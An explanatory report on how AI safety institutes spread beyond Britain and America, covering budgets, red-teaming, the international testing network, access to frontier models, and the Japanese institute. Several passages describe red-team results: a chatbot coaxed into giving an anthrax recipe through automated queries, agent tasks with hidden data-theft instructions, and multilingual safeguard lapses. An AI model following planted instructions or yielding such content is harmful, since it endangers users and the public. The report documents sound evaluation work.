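# How AI safety institutes and advocacy groups spread beyond the United States and the United Kingdom

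## The British and American originals and what it means to copy them

An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises the government, usually without any power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Governments in Asia, Europe, the Commonwealth and Africa have since set up or announced their own, and campaign and research groups concerned with AI risk have formed in many of the same countries. Most of the newer government bodies follow the British or American example in some way, but they vary a lot in how much of it they reproduce and in how much anyone in their own countries uses them.

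### What an institute does

Most of the work is testing. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes four specialists at the British institute (UK AISI) trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Deliberately attacking a system to test its safeguards is known as red-teaming. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute gives such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Other tests measure what a model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold. That spring the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than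 a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

Nobody has settled how to test these systems well, so an institute also has to research testing methods. By late 2024, UK AISI had released its testing software, Inspect, as open source and had begun work on "safety cases", structured arguments that a given AI system is safe in a given setting (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, features more recent results on its website, including a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people and a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, the open models now perform like closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

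The British institute also advises the government. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is a recent example. The two directors wrote it on 29 November, and Burnham quoted their conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. They believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, and they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

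Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other governments, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the institute will set out details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. Institutes also coordinate with one another, mainly through the group they launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

None of this binds companies, because UK AISI has no regulatory power. Its researchers do not learn how developers train their models, and it depends on developers for pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the public can use it. The main exception among comparable bodies is the European Union's AI Office, which can demand information from model providers and impose sanctions, as Variengien and Martinet explained in *AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

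### The British institute

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers don't need an Act of Parliament to create a directorate, so they could in principle close the institute as easily as they opened it.

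The British institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, a striking gap given that the leading American companies build most of the models in question. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), from the Associated Press, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year in London. The New York Times gives the British institute £360 million (about $480 million) and the American centre about $10 million "this year", but the British sum is almost certainly a total over several years. It would last about six years at £60 million a year.

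The budget is also growing. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million to last until 2030. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million but gives no period. If the estimate of current spending, £60 million a year, is about right, the new money would cover two more years.

The newspaper's figure of "roughly 100 employees" looks slightly low, because the institute itself claims more than 100 technical staff alone. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, and those below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. Some have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, and few governments could count on recruiting people willing to do that.

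In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The core of the testing seems to have changed little. In May 2024 the institute was testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could act autonomously, and could resist users' attempts to get round safeguards. Two years later its main subjects were cyber threats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, and it was also studying whether models detect when they are being tested.

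### The American centre

The American original has had a harder time. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, with $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024. It had supporters in both parties, but in early 2025 it narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, as Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The administration did not adopt the name in that headline.

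In June 2025, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Writers usually put "US" in front because Canada's institute has the same abbreviation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as deregulation, saying in a statement quoted by CDO Magazine, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Its posture changed, but it stayed inside NIST and went on evaluating models. In April 2026, for instance, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST (2025) now described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government.

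US CAISI was renamed a second time in the autumn of 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change followed an executive order in late September that directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", though for now the order defines the new term as the same technologies, as TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 wording about industry contact almost exactly, with "SI" in place of "AI".

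The changes within the centre matter more than the new names. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been doubling as acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will skew the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, the same as in 2024.

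### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues wrote their study in the autumn of 2024, before the British and American governments renamed their institutes, and it is best read now as a record of what other countries thought they were copying. Seven jurisdictions, all wealthy, then had an institute or something like one. Araujo and colleagues treated the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave" with shared traits. Each was part of government, employed technical people, and worked on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy in general. None had regulatory powers.

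The authors gave reasons for thinking that this design worked. Government status probably helped the institutes get access to models, because a company that refuses a voluntary request from the state may later face a compulsory one. It could also give them access to sensitive information from other agencies. The institutes could keep up with a fast-moving field because they were small and free from routine administration. Their lack of regulatory power seemed at the time to keep them out of political fights.

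The study grouped the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations (the testing described above) part of all three. It also found an unequal division of labour. Only Britain had published substantial evaluation results. The United States had detailed plans, and the study predicted that both countries would develop the tests that others would use. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and would take in the work of partners. A new institute could thus openly use British and American methods from its first day.

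Araujo and colleagues collected three sets of complaints about the institutes. The first concerned their scope. Some critics thought it too narrow, because testing a model in isolation reveals little about what it does in a hospital or a school, and people can game the tests. Others, mostly in the United States, thought that safety work of any kind would slow innovation. The second complaint was duplication. Standards organisations already existed, and if every country ran the same general tests on the same models, each extra institute would add less than the one before. The paper suggested that countries specialise according to their strengths. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, might work on the governance of computing power because of their place in the chip supply chain. The third complaint was that the institutes were too close to industry. An institute that needs a company's goodwill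 to see its models may go easy on the company, and the paper's main remedy was transparency.

Two years on, the point about political calm has held up worst. The American centre has no regulatory power to fight over, yet it has changed its name twice on political instruction and lost two directors in a year. Transparency has also fared poorly, as the Americans have stopped publishing test results and the British share much of their research only with certain agencies and companies.

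### Policy transfer and isomorphic mimicry

Political scientists call what the later governments were doing policy transfer. *Learning from Abroad* (2000), by David Dolowitz and David Marsh, defines this as a process in which people use knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas from one political system, past or present, to develop those of another. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes governments that copy something whole, take only the underlying idea, mix elements from several countries, or draw loose inspiration from abroad and build something quite different.

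Dolowitz and Marsh also explained why transfers fail, and their reasons fit AI safety institutes rather well. A government may know too little about how the original works. It may leave out whatever made the original succeed, since a small expert team is easier to copy than £60 million a year and early access to Anthropic's models. Or it may import a solution to a problem that few people at home are concerned about. Araujo and colleagues anticipated this last difficulty. They thought that developing countries might prefer a second wave of institutes with more interest in AI's benefits, and pointed to India, where people were mainly discussing health, education and agriculture.

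A harsher idea is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful one and gains legitimacy from the resemblance but remains unable to do the work. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why governments in poor countries so often fail to carry out their own policies, develop the idea in *Building State Capability* (2017). It comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. Andrews has used Uganda as an example. The monitoring group Global Integrity gave the country's anti-corruption laws close to full marks but scored their enforcement far lower.

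This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. When outsiders reward visible reform and cannot easily observe performance, it is easier to appear effective than to be effective. AI safety institutes are unusually prone to this problem. A body with the right name can represent its country at international meetings even if it has never tested a model. Because real institutes keep much of their work confidential, outsiders can have trouble distinguishing an active institute from one that does little.

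An institute may also lack staff for an innocent reason, because the government announced it before hiring people. For a year or two, nobody can tell whether such an institute lacks substance or is just new. The British case is reassuring partly because the money and the task force came before the institute.

### Yardsticks for an institute

Names and launch speeches are therefore poor evidence. For a government institute, five things are more informative:

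- **Legal basis.** Does a statute, a ministerial decision or only a press release stand behind it, and how easily could the next government shut it down?
- **Home budget.** How much money does its own state provide, over what period, and has the state actually paid it or merely promised it?
- **Own staff.** How many people work for the institute itself, as opposed to partner universities or officials who have other jobs?
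- **Model access.** Can it test frontier models (those at or near the limit of current capability) before release, or only what anyone can buy or download?
- **Domestic users.** Which ministers, regulators, legislators or companies in the country have done something because of its findings?

Applied to the originals, they give a less flattering picture than one might expect.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI (now CAISSI) |
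|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directorate of a ministry | Centre within NIST, renamed twice on executive instruction |
| Home budget | Roughly £60 million a year by estimate, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Own staff | Over 100 technical staff | Around a dozen in 2024, with departures since |
| Model access | Voluntary; the only non-American government body to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing in April 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers, plus tests of open-weight models |
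| Domestic users | Prime minister, security agencies, AI developers | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House; Congress is asking for the reports |

Neither body has a strong legal basis, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a statute elsewhere as proof of mimicry. The last row shows the sharpest contrast and probably deserves the most weight, since budgets and staff are only inputs. Even a small institute is doing its job if its findings lead a minister to change a decision or a company to repair a safeguard. Variengien and Martinet pointed out in 2024 that many countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems, so a fair test of a smaller institute has to allow for useful work that falls short of the British standard.

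Campaign and research groups outside government need different measures. The first is membership, counting only people who pay dues or turn up, since joining a mailing list is free. The second is the share of income that the group raises in its own country. The third is local leadership, meaning whether people in the country choose the group's aims or a head office elsewhere sets them. The last is access to legislators and the press, which shows up in committee invitations, meetings with members of parliament, and calls from journalists seeking comment. Membership matters more for a campaign than for a think tank, because a research organisation may have no members and still be the first one a parliamentary committee calls.

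### Foreign money and standing at home

The two originals suggest that foreign support doesn't necessarily weaken an institute's domestic standing. UK AISI relies on American companies for most of the models it tests, and an American leads its red team, yet the prime minister quotes it to Parliament. The British state accepts even more foreign support for its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Treasury. By contrast, US CAISI has domestic public funding and the world's leading AI companies in its own country, but it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its test results.

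Foreign support supplies inputs such as salaries, methods and access to models, while a group's standing comes from people at home who find its work useful, often without knowing or caring who paid for it. A grant from a foreign foundation can pay a local researcher for the two years it takes to earn a legislator's trust. Some groups might never get that far on domestic donations, particularly where few people give money to causes like this one.

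Foreign funding still carries risks. A funder abroad can steer an organisation towards questions that matter in San Francisco but seem irrelevant in its own capital. Opponents can call it a foreign front, which is an effective attack even when it is false. The money can also stop at short notice for reasons unrelated to the country. So the size of the foreign share is less informative than whether the organisation discloses it, who decides what the organisation works on, and whether anyone at home would keep it going if the money ended.

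## The international network and access to frontier models

Foreign support for a government institute consists mostly of testing methods and access to models. Much of the work on methods is done through the Network, which nine countries and the European Union formed in 2024. Access to the newest models comes from American companies, and in the autumn of 2026 the White House showed that it could cut off that access.

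### From Seoul to San Diego

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched the Network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, committed the signatories to very little. They "may" coordinate research, share resources or build evaluations together. There were no specific goals and no rules on leadership or voting, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a Microsoft-funded report published by the Washington think tank CSIS just before the first meeting. By default the members were equals, and each could choose which joint projects to enter.

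The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement, but the list the American government announced that September left them out and added Kenya.

Countries could join the network without having a safety institute. Shortly before the first meeting, Kenya and Australia had not said clearly whether they would set one up, and France had a new evaluation programme that was not officially called a safety institute. CSIS proposed that later applicants first show a minimum level of expertise, which suggests that the founders had required little of themselves. Members also don't have to take part in joint testing. The United States sat out the third joint exercise and remained a member.

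The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Just over a year later they met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference, and dropped "Safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced on 9 December 2025 that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

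The Network's two biggest members give different reasons for taking part. British ministers cite public trust, which they expect to speed up the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that US CAISI founded the Network and takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CSIS had argued that the United States should earn the leadership by contributing the most time and money, since the Network's practices would mainly affect American companies. US CAISI's funding of $10 million a year made a contribution of that size unlikely from the start.

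### One joint test, step by step

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The latest, from July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. UK AISI led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore's institute led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

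The participants began by collecting tasks. Public tests for agents were scarce, so they also took questions written for chatbots and changed "how can I do this" to "do this for me". France contributed tasks from an existing benchmark, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools an agent would need to attempt them. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or messages were sent. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others made a harmless request but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. A third kind was vague in a risky way, such as an order to send a document to someone who shared a name with another contact.

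The institutes then translated 156 tasks and 132 tools from English into each of eight languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They wanted a mix of languages with plenty of digital text and languages with little, and they relied on one another for fluent speakers. Most countries used machine translation for the first draft and had people correct it. Code was harder to translate than prose, because a tool could fail if the translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

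The agents were two models that Seah and colleagues call Model A, which was large and closed, and Model B, which was smaller and open-weight. They say they wanted variety in size and openness, but they don't say who chose the models. Two other models read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had behaved safely.

Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, its own open-source testing platform. It sent the records to the other institutes with a marking guide and a score calculator. Human annotators then marked the attempts in their own languages, on sheets that left out the judge models' verdicts to avoid swaying them. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's marking of the English results. France tried a different model and a reworded prompt for the judges. South Korea varied the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, which made no significant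 difference. It also compared models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally did better.

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%. The best scores had been around 99% in the Network's previous exercise, which used ordinary chatbot questions. The lower scores don't only reflect harmful behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed during execution. The comparison between languages is even weaker, since each result comes from a single run and three tasks can move a score by two percentage points.

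The finding about the judge models is probably the more useful one. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both tended to be too lenient, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Besides its ten tasks, Kenya supplied the Kiswahili translation, marking and analysis, and helped interpret the records from the cybersecurity strand. Four of its people are among the named contributors. The work gave them practice with a complete evaluation. It also produced a finding directly useful in Kenya, that an automated judge can't yet be trusted to mark safety tests in Kiswahili without a human check.

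Kenya had a smaller part in the previous exercise, in February 2025. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and Singapore then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Safeguards in the other languages were generally within 10% to 15% of the English level. Human markers also found a problem that a score would not have shown, which was that in Kiswahili, Malay, Cantonese and some other languages, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

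### What the members agree on

The talks in San Diego led to a list of eight points of consensus on evaluation, which the members published on 13 February 2026. A few are close to truisms. Evaluators should know what a test is for, describe each test separately, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. The rest ask for more work, as the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out:

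- Evaluators should disclose enough about their methods for others to repeat the test.
- They should decide whether they are measuring the best a model can do or what it would do in ordinary use, and choose the settings to match.
- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- They should give estimates of uncertainty and design tests whose results hold outside the laboratory.
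- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

The July 2025 fraud and leakage tests would have trouble meeting this standard. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unnamed "Model A", and with only one run per language, the tests cannot show how much scores would vary between runs.

Members had not settled five questions. The first was whether evaluators should use a "risk model", an account of how what they measure could lead to real harm. The others were what to test first when money and people are short, how much to publish without helping others reproduce dangerous capabilities, how flexible a reporting template should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including the software and tools around the model, when most existing methods test only the model.

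Three members had published answers by the time the Network met again, in Seoul in the summer of 2026. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for publishing nearly everything except details that could help someone misuse a model, such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons. France's advice, the most relevant to a small institute, was that evaluators should work out which decision their results could change, and for whom, and then begin with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The Network also finished its first best-practice document, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping proper logs. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as a complement to existing guidance, most notably NIST's.

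How active the Network remains is disputed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical survey of AI governance, calls its coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. That seems too strong. The United States missed the July 2025 exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting five months later and joined the February consensus. Still, no new joint exercise had appeared by October 2026. The members have moved from testing models together to writing guidance on how to test them, which takes fewer resources and commits them to less.

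### Mythos and the scarcest input

An institute can get most of what it needs without help from foreign companies. Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean testing tools, are free. The institute's own government provides staff and money, and the sums needn't be huge. CSIS found in 2024 that most institutes in the network had budgets of around $10 million a year and the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people.

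Few countries have a company that makes the newest models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" by this lack. Such a country can influence how companies deploy a model on its territory but has no power over them while they create it. An institute there can test the model after release and may find real faults, but by then the developer has already decided to release it. If the developer never releases the model to the public, the institute can't test it this way.

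Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reported that UK AISI got the model for safety testing under the usual voluntary arrangement, released its findings six days after the announcement, and was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for that purpose. If so, the Network's eight other non-American members had no such access at that stage, though some may never have asked for it. The eight include the European Union, whose AI Office has legal powers, but these are probably of little use against a model that its developer has not put on the European market.

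Liz Kendall, then the British technology secretary, responded to the episode by announcing at the end of April that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. She said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and promised to publish best practice on evaluating models at the July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain also has bilateral agreements with Australia and Canada. The new policy extends beyond the Network because it includes Germany, which is not a member and where Mythos had also set off a debate.

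Kendall could offer these countries lessons and methods but not Mythos, because sharing it was up to Anthropic. She added that nobody should see the policy as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

### Seventeen days without a guarantee

That relationship turned out to matter more than the institute's agreements with companies. Earlier in 2026 the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, and in June it improvised exemptions for trusted partners. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, concluded from this that diplomacy determines the terms of access. It advised governments to negotiate those terms directly and to treat access as a strategic dependency, with at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight model in reserve.

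In September Henry de Zoete, one of UK AISI's directors, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1, which the company had limited to a set of American organisations. He said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. MPs knew that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1 because he wrote to them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* had noted in April that no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a company declines to share a model.

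On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had spent that week in New York presenting the institute as a natural leader in AI safety.

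The Americans backed down in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced on the 12th that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The practical damage may therefore have been small. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country in Britain's position had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

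In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take its privileged position for granted. They counted 17 days between the report of the request and the restoration of access. Only legislation could give the institute the power to make companies share models. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers and studying how to identify and trace AI agents.

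They are right about the threat but understate it by emphasizing the companies' goodwill so heavily. OpenAI had handed over GPT-6 Astra only weeks before the White House stepped in. A British law could bind companies that want to sell in Britain but not the American government, so a company might have to choose which government to disobey.

### Shared costs or dependence

There is a good case that the Network saves its smaller members money and effort. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that countries with no AI developers of their own still face the risks of these models, and that a Network that pools expertise and resources is a promising way to deal with them. The multilingual exercise supports this. Each participant had to cover only one to three languages, whereas few institutes could find reliable speakers of all ten.

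A less friendly reading is that the Network makes small institutes reliant on British methods and American goodwill. The best evidence is in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which uses the published reports of all three joint exercises to tabulate what each member did. The first was a pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. Its report does not name the other participants, so the table cannot show what they did.

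| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led, ran models | Led on languages, ran models | Led on fraud and leaks, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Co-led, ran models | Led on cybersecurity, ran models | Led on cybersecurity, ran models |
| United States | Co-led, ran models | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Absent |
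| Japan | Not named | Co-led on languages, ran models | Translated, marked and analysed |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models, added measures |
| France | Not named | Supplied a cybersecurity test, marked answers | Supplied tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | Not named | Translated, marked and analysed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Commented only | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Translated, marked and analysed | Translated, marked and analysed |
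| Kenya | Not named | Marked and analysed | Wrote new tasks, translated, marked and analysed |

The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so poverty can't fully explain this, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement. They also warn that the reports may have left out some of the roles that institutes played.

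Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration", in which one side contributes labour or data while others control the framework and the machines. The label is harsh, because Kenya's institute went from marking answers to writing its own tasks in five months. Singapore also put the datasets and metrics from the multilingual exercise on Moonshot, where anyone can get them. Computing power needn't be out of reach either, since a South African university team in the same study built and tested language tools on its own hardware and some paid cloud services, with no outside funding. However, Kenya had no say in how its tasks were scored, and no public record shows that its institute has dedicated computing power. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant should get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, which would cost the leading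 institutes almost nothing if the models were open-weight.

The claim about British methods is only half true, because Singapore led or co-led all three joint testing exercises and the other participants used its marking guides and platform. Singapore, a city-state with no frontier developer, has had as large a role in the joint testing as Britain and a larger one than the United States.

The point about American goodwill is harder to dismiss, because membership gives no country a right to test unreleased models. Even Britain, the Network's coordinator, had to lobby to get its access back, and it had the help of a prime minister's visit to New York, a royal summit and one of the best testing teams in the world. Most other members would have much less to bargain with. It probably makes more sense for them to test models that are already on sale, in their own languages and for the frauds their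 citizens face, than to compete for a few days with the next model like Mythos.

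## Institutes placed inside existing agencies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each used an existing organisation to set up an AI safety institute in 2024. Japan put its institute in an agency that promotes information technology, South Korea put its in a state research laboratory, and Singapore gave the title to a university centre already working on related problems. Institutes can start quickly this way because the host already has offices, accountants and the legal power to hire people. But they must also work under the host's ministry, pay scale and budget rules, which have caused a good deal of trouble in Japan.

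### Japan's institute and the agency around it

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of a Japanese institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. It has no statute of its own, and its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency in June 2026. IPA answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical bodies take part in the institute's work, according to J-AISI (2026). The Cabinet Office leads a council on government policy, and the institute's director chairs a committee that decides on projects.

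The director, Akiko Murakami, spent two decades at IBM Japan and is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance company. Running a national institute while holding a senior job in business is odd, but the conflict of interest is milder than it would be if she worked for a developer of frontier models, since an insurer is a customer of AI companies.

The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening it. Some also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research laboratory. For example, the chief researcher, Kazuaki Nimura, lists a second post in an IPA engineering department in his slides for *AI-IRS* (2026), a talk on responding to AI incidents. The Cabinet Office gives the institute's budget as ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. This is a quarter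 of what US CAISI gets in a year.

IPA therefore gave the institute a legal identity and some of its staff. Since 2024, IPA has also taken on work in national cybersecurity, a security labelling scheme for connected products, and investments and loan guarantees for chip and AI companies. Toshimichi Matano, an IPA executive, lists these additions in *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* (2026) and warns that an agency growing this way can end up with its staff, money and information scattered among departments.

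### Guides, and who follows them

J-AISI has mostly written guides. Its guide to evaluation perspectives, first published in September 2024, lists what companies that develop or provide AI systems should check, including harmful output, false information, fairness, privacy and robustness. A companion guide explains how to run a red-teaming exercise. In fiscal 2025 the institute extended the first guide to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, and added more detailed procedures to the second after trying it on a prototype AI system. It also released an open-source tool and datasets for running the checks, and set up a task force of officials and companies to discuss how to develop the tool further, according to J-AISI's *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*.

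Unlike a model test, a guide doesn't produce findings, so its value depends on who follows it. The institute helped METI and the communications ministry with their AI Guidelines for Business and compared those guidelines with the American equivalent. Companies in its working group on healthcare and robotics share cases from practice that go into guidance for each field. This counts as domestic use, but neither J-AISI nor the Cabinet Office names a company that changed a product, or a ministry that changed a purchase, because of the evaluation guide.

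The Cabinet Office found that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and that it did not check models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or for attempts to steer users' opinions. It also found that J-AISI had not managed to direct the national laboratories with expertise in AI safety and only used what they produced. The National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI passed it to other countries under its own name. The electronics company NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks for harmful output, and J-AISI published that under its own name too. The Cabinet Office blamed these shortcomings on a shortage of staff and money.

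This sounds a lot like isomorphic mimicry, and the accusation comes from the office that coordinates Japan's AI policy. It is a little unfair, because the dataset and the tool both exist, and an institute with 31 people has good reason to commission work it can't do itself. The more serious gap is in testing a foreign company's model and telling ministers whether to trust it, which a government can't easily hand to a contractor.

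### The Japanese law and the expansion

Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, has affected the institute only indirectly. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (2026), Murakami summarises the law's main provisions, which include an AI strategy headquarters, a national AI plan and a duty on companies to cooperate with government measures. The law does not mention the institute, but a government plan may give it a new duty under the law. Article 16 requires the government to look into cases where AI harms people's rights, and the Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to give technical help with such investigations, for instance on deepfakes or discrimination in hiring.

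The extra money resulted from a political push in late 2025. The Japan News' *AI Safety Agency to Triple Staff to Bolster Defenses* (2025) reported that in November the government was planning to raise the institute's staff from about 30 to about 100 and to set aside ¥8.8 billion for this and related measures. In December a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to use UK AISI as its benchmark. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told two of her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, which she called the British level.

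The ¥8.8 billion in supplementary funding is about 23 times the previous year's amount. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, it is £44 million, nearly three-quarters of UK AISI's estimated annual spending. Some of it will go to a national laboratory for research on robots that work alongside people. The rest is for testing what models produce in Japanese, tools for checking AI agents, and preparations for a facility to test frontier models. A supplementary budget is a poor basis for permanent jobs because the government has to find the money again the next year.

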